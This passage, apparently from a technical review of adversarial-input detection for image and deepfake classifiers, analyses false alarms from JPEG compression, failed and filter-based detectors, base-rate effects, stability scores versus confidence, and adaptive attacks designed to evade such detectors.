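| 50 to 59 | 618 | 71.7% |
| 60 to 69 | 469 | 43.1% |
| 70 to 79 | 823 | 23.0% |
| 80 to 89 | 1,091 | 10.5% |
| 90 or above | 2,445 | 6.7% |

The overall false alarm rate in the table is about 27%. Even the group with the lowest rate had at least 13 times the pilot's rate, so compression may not be the only difference between the two sets. The groups total 6,002 images, presumably the ones the team counted as real, but the paper does not explain what happened to the other 18,402.

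The quality figures are estimates, so the table can't prove that compression caused the false alarms. An uncompressed image with a blocky texture could get a low estimate and also disturb the classifiers. A small experiment with known compression supports the explanation. The team altered 20 real images and computed the cosine similarity between their shifts and those of a cluster of suspected attacks. JPEG compression at qualities of 50, 70 and 80 gave similarities of 0.921, 0.964 and 0.952. Faint noise gave 0.890, rotation about 0.82, and blur and stronger noise between 0.64 and 0.77. The paper gives no similarity for the unaltered images, so it is unclear how much of the resemblance came from compression.

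Two groups can be separable even when their cosine similarity is high. In another test, a random forest separated 400 attacked images from 400 compressed real ones with an AUROC of 0.952, which the team took as a sign that training on compressed images could fix the problem. But the attacked images were all fakes, so the forest may partly have learned to tell fakes from real pictures. Compressed, unattacked fakes would have been a better comparison.

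### Why compression can resemble an attack

JPEG compression can change a classifier's output a lot while changing the image very little. In Kalita and Singh's experiments on CIFAR-10, compression changed the images about half as much as a brightness adjustment did, but it flipped 21.7% of predictions, compared with 2.8% for brightness. The effect depends on the images, and on a set of retinal scans, noise and blur flipped the most predictions.

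Another reason deepfake classifiers react to compression is that the real and fake images in their training data often have different processing histories. In *BIAS-ID*, Ricker, Fischer and Quiring (2026) trained a classifier on 800 real and 800 generated images in three ways. When they compressed both groups at random qualities, compressing test images hardly changed the average score. When they compressed only the real images, the classifier learned to treat compression as a sign that an image was real, and when they compressed only the fakes, it learned to treat compression as a sign that an image was fake.

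Ricker and colleagues also tested six published classifiers, including AIDE. The contest team's panel of eight included three versions of AIDE. Stronger compression moved AIDE's scores towards "real" for both real and generated images. Its accuracy even improved on one pair of datasets, so measuring accuracy alone would have missed the bias. Ricker and colleagues did not measure how compression changes the response to cropping, so the link to the 24 shifts is indirect. Still, several of the panel's classifiers probably respond to compression whether or not anyone has attacked the image.

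### A distance detector that caught nothing

Kim, Kim and Woo next tried the internal features of a single classifier. They used the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far an image's features are from a class's average, relative to how much that class normally varies in each direction. With features from near the end of the network, compression caused the same problem. The AUROC for separating attacked images from real ones compressed at quality 80 was 0.182 with one classifier and 0.072 with another, so the compressed images usually looked more abnormal than the attacked ones.

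They then measured the distance at five layers of DINOv2, a general-purpose image network, and used logistic regression to combine the results. The pilot had 100 images in each of four groups: real, compressed real, unattacked fake and attacked fake. The detector separated the attacked images from each of the other groups with an AUROC of 1.000.

On the full contest set, the detector caught 0% of attacks, and it missed all 1,002 of the team's own attacked images. Before this test, the team had recalculated the class averages and variation from the pilot and contest images together, but the regression was still calibrated to distances on the pilot's scale, and the average distance had risen from 224 to 1,514. The team tried to repair the detector five times, but it never caught more than 4.4% of their attacked images. The AUROC in cross-validation was still 1.000, so even a perfect ranking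 did not give a usable threshold.

The team blames the contest images' greater variety. That can't be the whole explanation, because more variation within a class makes the Mahalanobis distance smaller for the same image. The pilot's small size may have mattered more. A hundred images per group are too few to show how roughly a thousand features vary together, so the estimate needs heavy smoothing, which can hide directions in which ordinary images barely vary. With thousands of images, a small departure in one of those directions can produce a very large distance.

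### The logit change after a median filter

For the second repair, the team borrowed the median filter from feature squeezing. If $z$ is the classifier's logit for "fake" and $T$ is the 3 by 3 median filter, the suspicion score is

$$s(x) = |z(T(x)) - z(x)|$$

Using logits instead of probabilities made a large difference. For one classifier, the filter moved the logit by an average of 31.06 on attacked images and 0.85 on real ones. When the team calculated the change from stored probabilities, the average for attacked images was only 0.30, because computers round probabilities very close to 0 or 1 and most of the change is lost.

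They compared six deepfake classifiers built on the same CLIP image encoder. They expected the signal to be strongest in the classifiers whose training had changed CLIP least, but it was strongest in EFFORT, which modifies CLIP heavily, and they don't know why. The table gives EFFORT's AUROCs for four sources of attacked images. The last column is for the 3 by 3 median filter combined with a larger median filter, a blur and a reduction in colour depth.

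| Source of the attacked images | No compression | JPEG quality 80 | JPEG quality 80, four filters |
|---|---|---|---|
| The team's contest entries | 0.98 | 0.79 | 0.88 |
| Other AI-generated images | 0.81 | 0.58 | 0.64 |
| Face swaps | 0.89 | 0.68 | 0.74 |
| Faces with altered expressions | 0.89 | 0.72 | 0.76 |

At quality 70, the AUROC for face swaps was 0.47, no better than guessing, and no combination of filters gave a usable signal at that quality or below. The compression had probably removed most of the attack, leaving little for the filter to undo. *A study of the effect of JPG compression on adversarial images* (2016) found that JPEG compression often reverses small fast gradient sign attacks but not larger ones. Some of the undetected attacks at low quality may therefore have been harmless, but the team does not report how many still fooled the classifiers.

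The compressed columns show how well the signal still works when attacked and ordinary images have apparently had the same compression. They don't cover the case where only the ordinary images are compressed. An earlier test with two other classifiers did, and its combined AUROC was only 0.530. Combining several filters on one of those classifiers raised the AUROC to 0.998, but the defender would have to refit that combination for each classifier and source of images. For EFFORT, the team doesn't report the false alarm rate at a fixed threshold, the measure on which both earlier detectors had failed.

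They also did not test any adaptive attacks, and acknowledge that an attack aimed at EFFORT might fool both the classifier and the filter test at once. In earlier work, He and colleagues found that a median filter alone offers almost no protection against an attacker who plans for it.

### Ordinary processing and other detectors

The problem can also arise outside deepfake detection. *Spatial-Frequency Discriminability for Revealing Adversarial Perturbations* (2023) presents a detector that looks for unnatural frequency patterns, and names harmless noise and compression as likely causes of its false alarms. It reports that adding noisy and compressed images to the training data greatly reduces these false alarms. AEGIS uses JPEG compression to make some of its random views, so it could have a similar problem with images that are already compressed.

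The added images need to cover the kinds of processing expected in use. Yun and colleagues, whose layer-based detector had flagged most pixelated images, tested this with a related score that compares each altered image with its original. When they set the threshold for 5% false alarms using only noisy images, the score wrongly flagged 65.6% of cropped images and 54.3% of mirrored ones. Calibrating on all three kinds together brought every false-alarm rate close to 5%, but the detection rate was 88.4%, compared with 96.1% when they calibrated on cropped images alone.

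A change in what the images show can harm a detector as much as a change in how they were processed. Wan and Yang calibrated several detectors on ImageNet photographs for a false alarm rate of 0.5%, then tried them on satellite images. GeoLID, a detector that examines features at several layers, flagged 56.95% of the ordinary satellite images. Recalibrating it on satellite images cut its false alarm rate to 0.2%, but also cut its detection rate from 84.2% to 28.7%. Feature squeezing flagged only 0.45% of the ordinary satellite images without recalibration.

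*Provable Adversarial Detection* reports a more favourable result, an accuracy of 96.43% on images with Gaussian noise, and concludes that its detector does not mistake natural damage for an attack. But the benchmark it used also contains JPEG compression and pixelation, and the paper gives results only for Gaussian noise.

### How many alarms are real

Suppose a share $\pi$ of inputs is adversarial, and a detector has a detection rate $d$ and a false alarm rate $f$. By Bayes' rule, the share of alarms that are real is

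$$\frac{\pi d}{\pi d + (1-\pi) f}$$

If 1 input in 1,000 is adversarial, and the detector catches 95% of attacks with 6.7% false alarms, the forest's best rate on the contest images, this comes to

$$\frac{0.001 \times 0.95}{0.001 \times 0.95 + 0.999 \times 0.067} \approx 0.014$$

About 1.4% of alarms are caused by real attacks. Catching every attack would raise that share only to 1.5%. At the 87.2% false alarm rate for heavily compressed images, the share falls to about 0.1%. For half of the alarms to be real, the false alarm rate would have to be below 0.1%.

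Stefan Axelsson warned of this problem in 2000 for systems that detect intruders in computer networks. *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (2022) argues that researchers in that field still underestimate how low the false alarm rate must be, and that they should study false alarms as closely as correct ones. Researchers working on adversarial inputs have often accepted a false alarm rate of about 5%. *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (2019) used a rate 50 times lower and noted that practical use might require an even lower one.

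Such strict thresholds can make a detector miss most attacks. When Wan and Yang set a target false-alarm rate of 0.1% on ImageNet, feature squeezing caught only 21.5% of plain PGD attacks. If 1 in 1,000 inputs were an attack, about a fifth of its alarms would be real. Their own detector, VoteAlign, caught 99.97% with 27 false alarms per 100,000 images, so almost four fifths of its alarms would be real at the same attack rate. However, they trained VoteAlign on PGD images, and none of the attacks were designed to evade the detector.

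Yun and colleagues calculated how the best threshold depends on the frequency of attacks by weighting accuracy on ordinary images and robust accuracy according to how common each kind of input is. When fast gradient sign attacks made up 0.1% of inputs on CIFAR-10, overall accuracy was 91.75% at a 1% false alarm rate and 88.53% at a 5% rate. Their figures imply that it would be about 92.4% with no detector. The threshold with a 1% false alarm rate improves overall accuracy only when attacks exceed about 1.6% of inputs. The detector can still be worthwhile when attacks are rarer, because a successful attack may do more harm than rejecting an ordinary image. If attacks make up 0.1% of inputs, a successful attack would have to do about 16 times as much harm.

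## Flip rates compared with the model's own confidence

Every random view requires another run of the classifier, whereas the original run already provides a confidence score. To find out what a defender gains from the extra runs, Kalita and Singh compared stability with confidence in 201 evaluations on photographs and retinal scans. They then made five predictions about the results before testing attacked and unfamiliar images. Confidence was better at finding ordinary mistakes, but stability was much better at finding plain attacks.

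### The flip inequality

Suppose the classifier gives an image the label $a$ with margin $m$, and a change to the image moves the logits from $z$ to $z + \Delta$. If the label flips to $b$, then $b$ has at least drawn level:

$$z_b + \Delta_b \ge z_a + \Delta_a$$

Rearranging gives $\Delta_b - \Delta_a \ge z_a - z_b$. The right-hand side is at least $m$, because no class was closer to $a$ than the runner-up. The left-hand side is at most $|\Delta_a| + |\Delta_b|$. For any two numbers, the square of their sum is at most twice the sum of their squares, so

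$$m \;\le\; |\Delta_a| + |\Delta_b| \;\le\; \sqrt{2}\,\sqrt{\Delta_a^2 + \Delta_b^2} \;\le\; \sqrt{2}\,\|\Delta\|_2$$

A label can therefore flip only if the margin is at most $\sqrt{2}$ times the length of the logit change. With logits of 6 for cat, 3 for dog and 1 for fox, the margin is 3, so the label can flip only if the logit change has length at least $3/\sqrt{2} \approx 2.12$. The smallest such change lowers cat by 1.5 and raises dog by 1.5. A larger change doesn't always flip the label. For example, adding 10 to all three logits is a change of length 17.3, but the probabilities stay the same.

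Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama (2018), in *Lipschitz-Margin Training*, had used the same factor of $\sqrt{2}$ to train networks with guaranteed margins. Their version needs an upper limit on how much the logits can change per unit of change in the image, which is hard to calculate for a large network. Kalita and Singh instead measure the logit change directly.

They also use the inequality to predict an image's stability without making any views of it. For each of 1,000 unlabelled calibration images, they compute $\sqrt{2}$ times the largest logit change that any of their test changes causes. To allow a 5% risk, they take the 951st smallest of these values as a threshold and certify any new image whose margin exceeds it. The chance that an image from the same source is certified but still flips is then at most 5%. In 84 runs, this happened to 0.02% of images on average and never to more than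 0.3%. The certified labels were right 98.9% of the time, compared with 82.6% for the rest. However, the method certified only 1.2% of CIFAR-10 images for convolutional networks. It also offers no guarantee under attack, since attacked images don't come from the calibration source and PGD inflates the margin that the certificate relies on.

### When instability is redundant

Whether a label flips depends on the clean logits and on how the views move them. The defender already has the clean logits, so the views can add information only through the movement. Let $Z$ be 1 if the label is right and 0 if it is wrong, and let $\Delta_1, \dots, \Delta_K$ be the logit changes in $K$ views. Kalita and Singh state the condition for redundancy as

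$$(\Delta_1, \dots, \Delta_K) \perp Z \mid z$$

This condition means that, among images with identical logits, the views change the logits of correctly and incorrectly labelled images in the same way. Suppose two images both get logits of 6, 3 and 1, and the model labels both "cat", but one is really a fox. If blurring tends to change both sets of logits in the same way, a flip doesn't help identify the fox. Under this condition, no score that includes the flip rate or the change in confidence can have a higher AUROC than the best score computed from the clean logits alone.

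Confidence is only one score computed from those logits and may not be the best, so the result means that views could still improve on confidence somewhat.

To test the condition, they sorted the images in each of the 84 runs into ten groups by margin and checked whether the size of the logit change separated right labels from wrong ones within each group. The average AUROC was 0.515, and only 37 runs exceeded 0.5. The share of views that kept the label was only slightly better, at 0.535. Matching images on margin is looser than matching them on all their logits, but any large effect should still have shown up.

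### Six mild changes and one score

Each image gets one view per type of change. The table shows the settings and the share of labels that each change flipped, averaged over four networks. STL-10 has ten classes of photographs, like CIFAR-10, but its images are larger. OCTMNIST contains retinal scans of 28 by 28 pixels.

| Change | Setting | CIFAR-10 | STL-10 | OCTMNIST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation | 2 degrees | 9.8% | 3.6% | 0.0% |
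| Brightness | × 1.1 | 2.8% | 0.9% | 3.7% |
| Gaussian noise | $\sigma = 0.01$ | 6.1% | 1.8% | 21.9% |
| Contrast | × 1.1 | 2.5% | 0.7% | 3.6% |
| Blur | 3 by 3 pixels, $\sigma = 0.5$ | 9.1% | 2.2% | 14.9% |
| JPEG compression | quality 75 | 21.7% | 5.1% | 2.3% |

Rotating the retinal scans by two degrees flipped no predictions because it left the images unchanged. The images are so small that the rotation moves even the outermost pixels by less than half a pixel along each axis, and rounding returns them to their original positions.

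If $S$ is the share of views that keep the label and $D$ is the average change in top-class confidence, the consistency score is

$$C = \tfrac{1}{2}S + \tfrac{1}{2}(1 - D)$$

An image that keeps its label in five of six views, with an average confidence change of 0.06, scores about 0.89. Low scores are suspicious. Kalita and Singh tried other weights and other definitions of $D$, including one based on the full set of probabilities, but none changed the outcome of the comparison with the model's own confidence.

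### Mistakes on ordinary images

In this test, the AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen correct prediction gets a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. Frozen networks keep the features they learned on ImageNet and learn only a new last layer.

| Networks | Confidence | Margin | Consistency score | Label stability alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen convolutional networks | 0.876 | 0.874 | 0.819 | 0.700 |
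| Frozen transformers | 0.891 | 0.895 | 0.855 | 0.707 |
| Networks trained fully on CIFAR-10 | 0.920 | 0.921 | 0.904 | 0.781 |

For the frozen convolutional networks, consistency scored 0.057 lower than confidence (95% interval 0.043 to 0.073), and it scored lower in all 16 combinations of network and dataset. Measuring consistency requires seven runs of the classifier instead of one, and in practice it took 8 to 15 times as long. Adding both stability measures to a model that already used confidence and margin lowered the AUROC by 0.001. Strengthening the six changes made the score worse.

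Label stability was least useful for high-confidence predictions, where a defender would most want a second check. Among predictions with a confidence of at least 0.9, its AUROC was 0.508, compared with 0.773 for the margin.

Extra views did help when Kalita and Singh averaged the model's confidence over them. On the fully trained networks, averaging over mirrored and slightly shifted copies gave an AUROC of 0.939, compared with 0.920 for a single prediction. The average gives a better estimate of how likely the label is to be right, whereas counting disagreements discards most of the information in the views.

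A wrong label can also be very stable. On the retinal scans, the frozen networks were right only 57% to 66% of the time, yet their average consistency was at least 0.93. This is partly because 47% of the training scans were normal and only 8% showed drusen, a kind of deposit under the retina, while the test set had equal numbers of each class. One network recognised 12% of the drusen scans, and its wrong answers for them were as stable as its other answers. Kalita and Singh reproduced the effect on CIFAR-10 by removing 98% of the training images of birds and cats. The network then recognised only 9% of the birds and cats in the test set, but its label stayed the same in 82% of the views of those images.

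Bahat and colleagues found that their mirror test was slightly better than confidence at detecting ordinary ImageNet mistakes, but this advantage was not consistent across classifiers. The test beat confidence by 0.008 and 0.001 on two ordinarily trained classifiers for other datasets, but lost by 0.012 and 0.017 on two that had been trained partly on attacked images.

Features also seem to be partly redundant with confidence. *ShiftGuard* (Gogulapati, 2026) measured how far an image's features lie from the average for its predicted class, on one CIFAR-10 network. This distance had an AUROC of 0.822, against 0.923 for confidence, and adding it to a combination of confidence and entropy lowered the AUROC from 0.924 to 0.881. *A Canary in the Neural Mine* (Shin and Kim, 2026) found that comparing an image with training images of its predicted class, instead of with all training images, raised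 the AUROC of the feature score alone by 5.6 points, but by only about 0.2 points once the score was combined with confidence. Features still added some information when the paper removed the 512 directions in which they vary most and measured distances in what remained. This matched or improved on confidence in nearly every test, though the gains on strong networks were mostly small.

### Where confidence is misled

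The redundancy condition should fail when something corrupts the logits. Noisy photographs are a mild case of this. On a standard set of damaged CIFAR-10 images, Kalita and Singh found that consistency beat the margin by 0.05 to 0.11 on four kinds of noise, but did worse on blurred images. Blurring was the most useful single change for noisy images, with an AUROC of 0.878 compared with 0.753 for the margin. Blurring removes some of the noise, so a label that changes afterward probably depended on it.

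A defender can't easily exploit this. A model trained on clean images to combine stability with confidence gained only 0.009 on noisy images, and one trained on images with other kinds of damage gained 0.002. The gain was substantial, at 0.067, only when the training images included other kinds of noise.

### Plain attacks

Attacks are designed to corrupt the logits. Kalita and Singh ran ten steps of PGD against 14 networks trained on CIFAR-10 and measured how well each score separated attacked images from clean ones. They treated low confidence, low consistency and high feature drift as suspicious, and measured drift at the last layer before the logits, under the same six changes.

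| Measure | Budget 2/255 | Budget 4/255 | Budget 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 0.370 | 0.105 | 0.023 |
| Consistency, all six changes | 0.829 | 0.800 | 0.726 |
| Consistency, noise only | 0.583 | 0.224 | 0.061 |
| Label stability, all six changes | 0.761 | 0.774 | 0.709 |
| Feature drift | 0.914 | 0.936 | 0.888 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.723 | 0.800 | 0.875 |

Consistency beat confidence in every run at every budget, as predicted. Feature drift did better still, using the same views with almost no extra computation, which suggests that reducing the views to labels and top-class confidences discards much of their useful information.

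At 8/255, the AUROC of 0.023 for confidence means that the model was almost always more confident on attacked images than on clean ones. Flagging high confidence instead of low confidence would therefore have given an AUROC of 0.977, better than any other score in the table. At 2/255, the same rule would have reached only 0.630, and an attacker can evade it in the same way as a rule that flags low entropy.

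When faint noise is the only change, the consistency signal also rates attacked images as more stable than clean ones at the two larger budgets. The noise has a length of about 0.55 on a CIFAR-10 image, while the attack can have a length of up to 0.43, 0.87 or 1.74 at the three budgets. The stronger the attack is relative to the noise, the more stable the attacked image looks, much like the false stability of CLIP under weak noise. High confidence probably contributes too, because half of the consistency score depends on how much the confidence changes, and faint noise can hardly change a confidence of 0.9999.

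Gursoy and Mansard (2026), in *TriScore*, reached a similar conclusion with ImageNet networks. They estimate how small a change in the late features would erase the margin. On ordinary images this estimate largely duplicates the model's confidence, but the part that confidence doesn't explain still separates attacked images from clean ones. They combine the estimate with a score based on the logits and with the divergence between predictions for the image, its mirror image and a crop. Averaged over ten plain attacks, the combination had the highest AUROC of 16 detectors on all four networks, but only 0.62 to 0.72. They acknowledge that the combined detector does not withstand an attacker who knows about it.

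### An attack with a penalty on instability

Kalita and Singh also tested an adaptive attack on four of the networks, with 20 steps. It looks for an image $x'$ within the budget that maximises

$$\mathrm{CE}(x', y) \;-\; \frac{\lambda}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\Big[\mathrm{CE}\big(T_k x', \hat y(x')\big) + \big|c(T_k x') - c(x')\big|\Big]$$

$\mathrm{CE}(x', y)$ is the cross-entropy, which is high when the true class $y$ has a low probability. The bracketed term is the penalty, which grows when the views $T_k x'$ give a low probability to the image's current label $\hat y(x')$, or when the top-class confidence $c$ changes. When computing gradients, the attacker treats JPEG compression as if it had no effect. The attacker also draws noise separately from the defender.

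| Budget | Penalty weight $\lambda$ | Attacks that change the label | Consistency AUROC, attacked against clean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4/255 | 0 | 98% | 0.81 |
| 4/255 | 1 | 70% | 0.67 |
| 4/255 | 5 | 6% | 0.09 |
| 8/255 | 0 | 100% | 0.76 |
| 8/255 | 1 | 86% | 0.67 |
| 8/255 | 5 | 9% | 0.05 |

These results appear to show a trade-off. Most attacks still succeed under a moderate penalty but are somewhat detectable, while a heavy penalty makes the images look more stable than clean ones but rarely lets the attack change the label. Kalita and Singh conclude that an attacker using this objective can fool the model or keep its predictions stable, but seldom both. They tested only one objective, do not claim robustness, and note that stronger or differently weighted attacks may avoid the trade-off.

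The caution is justified, because the objective hinders the attack. The penalty rewards stability of the image's current predicted label, which at the start is the true label. Suppose there are two classes and all views give the same probabilities as the image. The table gives the value of the objective at each stage of an attack that moves the model from a confident right answer to a confident wrong one.

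| Label and its probability | $\lambda = 0$ | $\lambda = 1$ | $\lambda = 5$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right, 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.00 | −0.04 |
| Right, 0.90 | 0.11 | 0.00 | −0.42 |
| Right, 0.60 | 0.51 | 0.00 | −2.04 |
| Wrong, 0.60 | 0.92 | 0.41 | −1.64 |
| Wrong, 0.90 | 2.30 | 2.20 | 1.78 |

Without a penalty, every step towards the wrong label raises the objective. At $\lambda = 1$ the two terms cancel until the label changes, so only small differences between the image and its views can guide the attack. At $\lambda = 5$ the attack makes the model more confident in the right label. A confident, stable wrong label still scores highest, but a search that follows gradients has to pass through much lower values of the objective to reach it. The cancellation is only approximate because real views differ from the image, but the pattern matches the measured success rates well.

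The objective also ranks some failed attacks above successful ones. At $\lambda = 5$, an input that gets the right label with confidence 0.99 scores higher than one that gets a wrong label with confidence 0.60. Tramèr and colleagues found the same fault in several of the evaluations they examined, and they advise against adding terms to the loss unless simpler attacks have failed.

A simpler attack would choose a wrong class in advance and raise its probability in the image and all its views together, so that the terms of the objective don't conflict. This applies expectation over transformation, which also defeated the dropout detector. Another option is a method built for conflicting objectives, such as the selective or orthogonal attack. A real trade-off may still exist if the boundary's curvature puts stable wrong labels out of reach of a small budget, but this experiment can't separate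 that effect from the faults of the objective. Kalita and Singh also report no adaptive attack on feature drift, their best detector of plain attacks.

### Fooling the model and the detector at once

The two result columns for the adaptive attack don't show how many images both fooled the model and evaded the detector. At 8/255 with the heavy penalty, 91% of the attacked images kept their original label. If the AUROC of 0.05 covers all attacked images, as its description suggests, it mostly reflects failed attacks. The successful 9% alone could have had an AUROC of up to about 0.56, which would mean they didn't look unusually stable. In line with this, the consistency score separated right from wrong labels among those attacked images with an AUROC of 0.82, so the successful attacks tended to be less stable than the failed ones.

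Joint success at a fixed false alarm rate, the share of all attempts that produce a wrong label and raise no alarm, would show whether the penalty helped the attacker. Bryniarski and colleagues report this measure at false alarm rates of 5% and 50%. The figures published for the penalty and the plain attack only set limits on it. At a false alarm rate $f$, a detector with an AUROC of $A$ can catch at most $A/(1-f)$ of the attacked images. For the moderate penalty at 8/255 and 5% false alarms, that is 71%, so joint success lies between 15% and 86%. For the plain attack, it lies between 20% and 100%. These ranges overlap too much to show whether the penalty helped or hurt the attacker.

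The evasion rate also depends on which attacks are counted. Vashagh and Razavi-Far keep 1,000 successful attacks for each test and report how many evade the detector. That works when nearly every attack succeeds, as theirs mostly did. With the heavy penalty, the same method could give an evasion rate of 100% for an attack that fails to fool the classifier 91% of the time. An attacker can also try several penalty weights on each image and keep whichever result works, so a fair test would count the attack on an image as successful if any of the weights gets it past both the classifier and the detector.
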